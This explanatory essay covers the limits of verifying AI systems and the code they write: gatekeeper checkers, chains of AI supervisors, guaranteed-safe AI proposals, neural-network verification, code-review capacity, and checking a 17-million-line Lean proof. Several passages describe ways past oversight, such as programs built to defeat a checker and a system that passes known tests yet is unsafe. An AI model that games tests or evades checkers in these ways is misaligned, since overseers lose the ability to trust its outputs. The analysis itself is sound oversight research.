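| Approach | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only programs that come with a proof | Proof-carrying code | Safe programs whose authors cannot supply a proof |
| Accept only programs that an analyser can prove safe | eBPF, which runs small added programs inside an operating system's kernel | Safe programs that the analyser cannot handle |
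| Limit how much each program can compute | Ethereum transactions | Longer computations |
| Block forbidden actions as they happen | Runtime monitors | Knowing in advance what the program will attempt |

Let P be the set of safe programs, O the programs that the gatekeeper has to accept, and A the programs it does accept. The gatekeeper needs

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If O were all of P, A would have to equal P, and no algorithm could decide membership. But if O contains only programs of some simple form that the gatekeeper can recognise, the task may be easy.

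Every sound checker fails to approve some safe programs. Consider a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that the checker would accept. A sound checker never accepts such a certificate, so the program never takes the action. The program is safe, but the checker can never approve it. This program is longer than the checker by only a fixed amount. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit from the amount of information in each case to be verified, which holds however much computing power the verifier has.

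A time limit makes every case decidable, because the checker can run the program until time runs out. But no checker can always be right and always be much faster than running the program, because a program can run a faster checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Pérez-Acle tried this against eight checkers. At every time limit he tried, the one that ran the program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were wrong about the programs written to defeat them.

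Such programs rarely arise by chance. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs that were 24 instructions long. However, random programs may not resemble the code that AI systems write, especially code designed to get past a checker.

### Using one general AI to supervise another

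Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that when AI systems supervise one another, each verifier needs another to check it, without end. The paper defines safety as any non-trivial semantic property, and a self-modification rule as an algorithm that takes a system's code and returns the code of its next version.

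The main theorem applies Rice's theorem to whether a system's safety survives a change. It assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, and that the rule for changing systems turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. It also assumes that a system that never gives any output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after the change. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next change will leave its safety status the same.

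A second AI could supervise the first, a third could supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor less capable than the system it supervises will have blind spots. A supervisor that is equally general and can modify itself is subject to the same theorem. However many supervisors there are, nobody has certified that the last one will keep working correctly.

The best reply is that the theorem concerns all possible supervisors, whereas a real chain contains particular ones. Even if no algorithm can classify every supervisor, it may be possible to prove that a given supervisor is correct. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can in principle verify any fixed, finite system, although it may take far too long. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that whether a real system ever becomes unsafe undetected is "an empirical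 question about that system's specific behaviour".

The supervisor can also be a fixed proof checker, rather than a general AI, that blocks any action without a valid proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the AI would then be unable to take safe actions whose proofs are too long. That would make the AI less useful, perhaps much less useful, but it wouldn't create an endless regress.

A rule of adopting only changes with a valid proof of safety would never make a safe system unsafe, so the theorem would not apply to it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a similar early design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change would raise its expected utility. Löb's theorem limits which successors such a system can approve. Also, a proof of higher utility is a proof of safety only if the measure of utility captures safety.

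If the gate that approves changes can make mistakes, its error rate has to keep falling. Suppose it accepts 0.1% of unsafe changes. After 1,000 unsafe proposals, there is a 63% chance that it has accepted at least one. If the error rate instead starts at 0.1% and halves each time, the total chance stays below 0.2% forever. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) states two requirements for a gate of this kind:

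Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞,

where δₙ is the chance of accepting an unsafe change at step n and TPRₙ is the chance of accepting a safe one. A gate that rejects everything meets the first requirement, but the system never improves. The paper proves that some kinds of gate cannot meet both requirements and that others can.

Gumbau Mezquita also shows that a system can pass a fixed series of tests at every stage and still be unsafe. The system in the proof behaves correctly only on the inputs the tests cover, so building it requires knowing the tests in advance.

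### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 FORC conference, derive a different limit from three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people *trusts* a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

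They prove that no system can have all three properties. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always stop. They construct a program G whose input is another program P and a record T of A's reasoning. G works as follows:

1. If T is not a valid record of A concluding that P always stops, stop immediately.
2. Otherwise, run P on the pair (P, T) and return a different answer from the one P gives.

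If A is accurate, G always stops, because G runs P only when A has concluded that P always stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove in a few lines that G always stops. But A can never reach this conclusion. If it did, we could give G its own code and the record of A's reasoning, and G would have to return an answer different from its own.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other semantic properties, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities, where there is a program that provably stops with at least 99% probability, but the system always abstains on it.

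The best reply is that the humans' advantage comes from an extra premise, that A is accurate, and not from better reasoning. Without that premise, they can prove only that if A is accurate, G always stops, and A might be able to prove that too. But A cannot assume its own accuracy, for much the same reason that a proof assistant cannot prove its own soundness.

The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, because a single unsolved problem is enough to fail it. If a program could reproduce a mathematician's reasoning, we could construct a version of G for that mathematician. Colleagues who trusted the mathematician could prove that this version always stops, but the mathematician could not, and so would lack human-level reasoning under this definition.

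Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that training A to solve its own version of G would not help for long, because the new system would have a new version of G. This limit matters little for proof checking, since a checker can be accurate and trusted without reasoning as well as a human.

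### Proposals for provable and guaranteed safety

If proofs about particular systems are possible, we can try to build AI systems that come with them. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that a powerful AI could find a proof about a system as complicated as a language model. People would need to understand only the specification and a proof checker of perhaps a few hundred lines, not the proof itself. Tegmark and Omohundro also thought it unreasonable to assume that AI would take decades to automate program verification. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof in 2026, which supports them on this point.

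*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a more general framework with three components. A world model predicts how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally this evidence is a proof. If that is too difficult, it could be a proven limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that the system gets closer to meeting the specification as it receives more data or computing power. The framework doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works internally.

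The main objection is that harm has no agreed formal definition and nobody has an adequate model of the world in which it happens. An engineer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But proving that the program's messages will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's computer would require a model of that computer that includes the fault.

Even the boundary of the model can be hard to draw. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) aims for AI systems that provably meet mathematical requirements. But in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the paper says it may be "impossible even to precisely define the interface" between a system and its environment. A model that allows for too many possibilities may also produce so many false alarms that verification is useless in practice.

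A stronger proof cannot make up for a faulty world model, just as extra rounds of a random test cannot make up for a faulty checker. Reducing the risk of a faulty world model means testing and improving it.

Tegmark and Omohundro respond that provable safety can achieve a lot with properties that are easy to specify, even if nobody can yet formalise "Don't harm humans". Their argument is a good reason to verify software and hardware that an AI might attack or misuse, but it does not show that an AI is safe when it gives advice or persuades people.

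### What guaranteed-safety research had achieved by 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme set out to develop a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would check the actions of other AI systems, and to use it in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

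In November 2025, ARIA (2025) published an interview about its decision to stop selecting a team for the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's leaders now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway, so developing their own safeguarded AI workflow seemed less worthwhile. In 2026, the programme's work on applications turned mainly to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

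ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* puts more emphasis on open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software and other products. It also raises the question of how researchers could widen the range of systems they can model and specify. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the programme's success will depend on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical field.

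The clearest successes by late 2026 were in verified software, such as con-leche and the libraries that OSS-Verify repaired, because these have precise specifications that do not require a model of human society. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the proposals for guaranteed-safe AI "speculative".

### Which properties of neural networks can people verify?

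Once trained, a basic neural network performs a fixed series of calculations on each input and always finishes, so Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying it. Verification is hard because there are so many cases to check. Many networks use *ReLU units*, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One unit calculates max(0, x), another calculates max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A quick method is to bound each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so this shows only that the output is at most 2. An exact method is to check two cases. If x is positive, the output is x, and otherwise it is −x, so it never exceeds 1.

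In the worst case, each additional unit in a neural network doubles the number of cases to check. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so practical tools have to rule out most of them without checking each one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to do this for networks that had 300 ReLU units each and were meant to help drones avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that many of these networks never advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

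For larger networks, researchers often try to prove *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed a method that does not require looking inside the network. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image and chooses the label that the network gives most often. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each pixel value and one label wins about 84% of the time, no change smaller than about σ can make another label win. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The winning percentage is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

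This method works for image classifiers with millions of parameters, and exact tools have improved since Reluplex. But both produce results about simple properties of outputs over a precisely defined set of inputs. Robustness, for example, guarantees that similar images receive the same label, but the label may still be wrong. For a chatbot, a small change to the input, such as adding "not", may call for a completely different answer.

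Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the network as little as possible. They recommend surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods and that step in when the network does something unsafe. This works well if the simpler system can recognise danger on its own, for example by stopping a machine that exceeds a speed limit. But the system guarding a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which usually takes another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different recognition methods and limiting each to narrowly defined conditions, but the car's safety still depends partly on networks that nobody has fully verified.

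## How much can people check by reading?

When code or mathematics comes without a formal proof, people usually check it by reading it. A reader can notice that a specification doesn't describe what was intended, which no kernel can do. But people read slowly and miss mistakes, and AI systems now produce code and proofs much faster than anyone can read them.

### How theorems come to be believed

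De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the best-known case for human checking in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that a proof is a message, and that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through what they do with that message. A mathematician explains a new proof at a blackboard, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers who find the proof convincing restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. Somebody may notice a mistake at any of these stages. Important theorems get a lot of this attention. By 1979 mathematicians had more than fifty proofs of one law about prime numbers, at least half a dozen of them by Gauss.

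Careful reading may not be enough to find an error. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's, although at least one proof had to be wrong. A third group then obtained a proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider.

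Formal verifications of programs received none of this treatment. They were long, shallow chains of algebra that nobody would sketch on a napkin or read for pleasure, so people had to believe them blindly or not at all. De Millo and colleagues also thought real software was too irregular to verify. The payroll of the French national railway, for instance, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They saw no reason to think a proof could still hold after a change to one line of the program, and they predicted that nobody would ever verify a large system that did real work.

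### The reply from advocates of formal methods

Most of the letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979) praised the article, but the computer scientists Leslie Lamport and W. D. Maurer defended verification. Lamport compared testing a program to checking a geometry theorem on a few drawings, and did not believe that "a general election" should decide whether a theorem was correct. He asked programmers to meet mathematicians' ordinary standards by publishing a convincing argument with each program. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport granted that the article contained excellent observations, but complained that it compared sensible engineering without any verification to an unrealistic version of verification that only naive supporters believed in.

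In reply to the point about readability, Maurer said that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, because people trust the compiler. He hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. He also pointed out that when a programmer changes one part of a program, the proofs about the unchanged subroutines still hold. But he estimated that verifying a two-page program for writing cheques would cost about $10,000, and admitted that this was not worth the money.

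De Millo and colleagues replied that there was no objective evidence that verification worked even as well as casual testing. That was a reasonable objection in 1979. Random testing has since provided such evidence, finding bugs in the middle stages of every compiler tested except CompCert, which is verified. The verification of seL4 also disproved their prediction about large systems. Their warnings about specifications have held up better, since people have found bugs in verified software.

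They also did not foresee that formal proofs would develop their own social process. Few people read a proof term, but many read what proofs depend on: a kernel's source code, and the definitions and theorems in Mathlib, whose contributors review, generalise and reuse one another's work.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

A proof is *surveyable* if it is short and clear enough for a person to follow from beginning to end. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that was not. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and considered the smallest such map. The proof has two parts:

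1. Every such map must contain at least one of roughly 1,500 arrangements of neighbouring countries.
2. If a map contains one of these arrangements, there is a smaller map whose colouring with four colours would yield a four-colouring of the original.

The smaller map needs only four colours, because the original was the smallest that needs five. The original therefore needs only four as well, which is a contradiction. Appel and Haken worked out the first part largely by hand, over hundreds of pages of diagrams. The second part took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

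The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. In his view, proofs had always been convincing, possible for a person to check in full, and possible to formalise. Nobody had checked the computer's part of this proof by hand, so mathematicians were relying on something like a physical experiment. He imagined a brilliant Martian called Simon, whose colleagues trust him so much that they start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. We have better reasons to trust computers than they had to trust Simon, but those reasons come from experience of machines, so Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical.

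Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused being a proof with being a proof that people can check. On this view, surveyability matters because it helps us find out whether we have a proof, and a computer can help with that too. Teller's distinction seems right to me as a matter of definition, but it doesn't answer Tymoczko's point about evidence, which also applies to long proofs written by people. A mathematician who has reached page 300 relies on remembering that they checked page 10, and usually on other people's word for the theorems the proof cites.

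In Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, the part that people could check by reading was not necessarily more reliable than the part done by computer. In 1981 a student named Ulrich Schmidt examined about 40% of the part done by hand and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken later repaired. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq that covered both parts, based on the simpler argument that Robertson and colleagues had published in 1996.

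In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that equal spheres can fill at most about 74% of space, as they do when stacked like a greengrocer's oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees worked on it for several years. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations, and the journal's editor told Hales that they had run out of energy.

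The 99% figure was a judgement rather than a measurement, so Hales started a project to produce a formal proof. A large team completed it in 2014 using HOL Light and Isabelle, and it confirmed the theorem. During the project, Hales and colleagues published a list of corrections to the original proof.

Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek went much further beyond human reading in 2016. They asked whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so no computer could try them all. Instead, they turned the question into a logical formula. For the numbers 3, 4 and 5, it states that

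(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅),

where x₃ means that 3 is red. The first bracket rules out three blue numbers and the second rules out three red ones. The full formula has a similar pair of brackets for every such triple, and a program proved that nothing satisfies it.

The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 1,000 characters a minute without sleeping would need about 380,000 years to read it. But a person can read how the formula is constructed in a few minutes, and a program can check the proof. Other researchers later confirmed the result with a checker they had verified in Coq.

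### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

Mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups for other people to read, but very few have read it all. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians published the proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

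Mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups as complete in the early 1980s, but one case depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. They found this serious gap by reading and discussing each other's work. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004, in two volumes with more than 1,200 pages.

In 2026 Axiom, an AI company, used dozens of AI agents to formalise the whole proof in Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems this exposed were minor:

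- typographical errors
- errors in tables
- missing hypotheses, conditions that a statement needs but does not mention

One example of a missing hypothesis is the claim that if ab = ac, then b = c. This is false when a is zero, but a reader who overlooks this case will not notice. Lean rejects any attempt to prove the claim until somebody adds the condition that a is nonzero.

Axiom also counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps in the classification. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for this theorem and prove it in a different way. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

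Kempe's theorem about maps was also true despite his faulty proof. Both cases suggest that mathematicians are better at recognising true theorems than at checking every step. But many people wanted to be sure of these famous theorems, and most new results get far less attention. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that three of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 were retracted, all because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code.

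Errors matter more in software than in mathematics, because a theorem can still be true when a step in its proof is wrong, but a computer executes the faulty line of code.

### What code reviewers catch

Programmers usually ask a colleague to read each change to a program before adopting it. Researchers measured how well this works long before AI wrote much code, and their results are a useful baseline.

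At IBM in the 1970s, Michael Fagan organised formal inspections in which small teams read code at roughly 100 to 150 lines an hour. In one business program, inspections of the design and the code found 82% of the errors discovered during development. This figure overstates the share of all errors that inspections caught, because it leaves out those that nobody discovered. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed two collections of 371 and 246 programs whose programmers had reviewed their own work. Programmers who read at most 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects in their code, and reading speed made a difference even after allowing for the programmers' ability.

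The size of a change also matters, and so can the order in which reviewers see its files. Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli planted defects in one small change and two larger ones, then asked 50 people, mostly professional programmers, to review them. The reviewers were significantly more effective at finding defects in the small change. Enrico Fregnan and colleagues planted two defects in different files and varied the order in which 106 participants saw the files. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first, but the order made no difference for the other defect.

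Data from companies fit these experiments but are weaker evidence. SmartBear, which sells tools for code review, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Some may have read quickly because the code was simple.

Google has kept code reviews fast partly by keeping changes small. In 2018 Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues reported that the median change at Google was 24 lines long, that half of all reviews finished within four hours, and that programmers spent about three hours a week reviewing. Finding defects is only one purpose of code review. In 2013 Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird classified reviewers' comments at Microsoft and found that only about one in seven concerned a defect. Many of the others suggested ways to make the code clearer.

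### Reading code that AI wrote

The same reviewers now read a lot of code written by AI. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on practitioners' writing about this, including a 2025 report by CodeRabbit that AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human code. CodeRabbit sells code review, and AI models have improved since then.

People do not always check as carefully as they think they should. In a survey that the software company Sonar published in January 2026, 96% of programmers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. The 48% is self-reported, so the true figure may be lower.

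In a controlled experiment, Rosalia Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked 29 experts to review programs, sometimes starting from a review written by a language model. Experts given the model's review focused on the places it mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor problems than experts who worked alone, but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

Programmers can also misjudge how long checking takes. In a trial by the evaluator METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and AI tools were allowed on a randomly chosen subset. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of late 2026 are far more capable, so the slowdown is weak evidence about them. The misjudgment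 is more likely to persist, because it came from the programmers rather than the tools.

Relying on AI may make people worse at reading code too. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The group with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is the skill a reviewer needs most.

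Large volumes of code also make people wait. Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and a reviewer can finish μ a day on average, with the time for each varying randomly. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to approval is

1 / (μ − λ) days.

When reviewers are already busy, a small rise in the number of changes submitted can cause a long delay. If a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and 5 arrive, each comes back after a fifth of a day on average. With 9 a day, the average is one day, and with 9.9 it is ten days. If more than 10 arrive each day, the queue grows without limit. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use completed 98% more changes than teams with low use, and that their reviews took 91% longer.

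### How many reviewers would it take?

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) also reports a 45-fold rise in output. Anthropic had earlier reported smaller increases. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and its *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025.

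To see what these numbers mean for reviewers, suppose an engineer used to contribute L lines a day and now contributes g times as many. If a reviewer reads r lines an hour and can concentrate for h hours a day, each engineer needs

gL / (rh)

reviewers. The table assumes that L is 100, r is 200 and h is 4. The last column shows what happens if the time for reading stays at the original half an hour a day. It assumes that a reviewer finds half of the defects in the code they read and chooses that code at random.

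| Growth in output | Lines a day | Hours of reading a day | Reviewers per engineer | Defects found in half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 3 times | 300 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 17% |
| 8 times | 800 | 4 | 1 | 6% |
| 45 times | 4,500 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 1% |

With a 45-fold rise, a company with 1,000 engineers would need about 5,600 people to read code full time, and they would still miss half the defects. The starting figure of 100 lines a day is illustrative, and some lines, such as automatically generated tables, hardly need reading. But even a fifth as many readers would be more than one for every engineer.

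Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the analytics company GitClear in which programmers produced about four times as much code but delivered roughly a tenth more value. The extra code still needs review unless someone decides to skip it.

Formal proofs pose the same problem on a larger scale. Axiom's version of the classification has 43.1 million lines of Lean. At 200 lines an hour, four hours a day and 220 days a year, one person would take about 245 years to read it. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so people don't have to read them, but most software has no comparable checker.

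In practice, organisations read less of their code. Anthropic wrote that people were skimming many changes instead of reading them carefully, and it now runs AI reviewers on nearly every change. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* nevertheless describes human review as a growing bottleneck at Anthropic. Osmani reports that AI agents take part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

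The remaining reviewers can spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm. A team might let automated tests decide whether to accept a new colour scheme, but have two engineers read every change to the code that handles passwords. This only works if someone recognises which changes are dangerous. A change labelled as a new colour scheme might also alter the login page, and a reviewer who trusts the label won't read that part of the code.

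## How can a proof of 17 million lines be checked?

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude and published it only as Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no comments. This is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

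Someone who read 400 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would take about 21 years to read the proof once. They would probably also miss many errors, since careful programmers reviewing their own code at half that speed find only about half of the defects.

Nobody had to read the proof to certify it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct. The certification followed four questions about AI-written Lean code that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted on the Xena blog eight days earlier. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises all four:

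1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can answer all of these except the first.

### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. When s is greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

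and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, there is a very tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

Mathlib already contained a one-line definition of the hypothesis, which experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted. In ordinary notation, it is:

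For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines each condition by removing it. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the point where the zeta function has no value, because the sum there becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. But every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0 happens to give Mathlib's version a value of about −0.977 at that point.

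If the convention had produced 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. An early version left out the condition, until Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The value is not 0, so the condition turned out to make no difference.

Alpöge's release proves four more theorems. One restates the hypothesis, and the other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … These statements were new, so they had received less scrutiny than Mathlib's. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. They would be false if they also covered zeros with real part 0, because some L-functions contain the factor 1 − 2⁻ˢ, which is zero when s = 2πi/ln 2, whose real part is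 0.

All five statements fit in about twenty lines. A reader also has to check or trust the Mathlib definitions those statements use, such as the definition of the zeta function.

There is another way to test whether the statement is right, which is to look at what follows from it. Maier reports that the proof, combined with an existing piece of Lean code, also yields Robin's inequality, which mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. For every whole number n above 5,040, it states that the divisors of n add up to less than

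e^γ × n × ln(ln n),

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Robin's inequality does not mention complex numbers or the zeta function. Someone who suspects a mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can therefore read this much more elementary statement instead.

### Why somebody has to read the statement

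Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People tend to notice this kind of mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the checker has a bug.

A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone remembers to exclude 0 but also requires a and b to be less than n. The statement is now true and has a very short proof. Let b be at least as large as a. If aⁿ + bⁿ equalled cⁿ, then c would be at least b + 1, and so

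cⁿ ≥ (b + 1)ⁿ ≥ bⁿ + nbⁿ⁻¹ > bⁿ + bⁿ ≥ aⁿ + bⁿ,

which is a contradiction. Every kernel would accept this proof, and only a reader would notice that it does not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

Reading the statement is harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is in a file that imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including the definitions of most of the 26 exceptional groups. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take only 14 hours, but the reader must be an expert. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully.

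He thought by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the classification would be false and the proof should fail. But if a definition accidentally covered too many groups, the theorem would become easier to prove, and a proof would not reveal the mistake.

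Until somebody proves or disproves an open conjecture, people have to judge its formal statement, and the code that statement relies on, mainly by reading them. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Lean code can also be correct but prove less than people assume. Many of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers from October 2026 came with Lean code. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that came with code and found that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considered the corollary impressive too, and noted that OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main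 theorems. But a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily conclude that a computer had checked the proof of the whole conjecture.

### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

Even if the Lean code proves the right theorem, the written proof that comes with it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an AI model a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. When x is 0, this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean version, and Lean accepted it even though the written proof was still wrong.

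They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI published a written proof that solutions can develop infinite speeds, along with a Lean version. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the paper and the code give different bounds and prove them differently.

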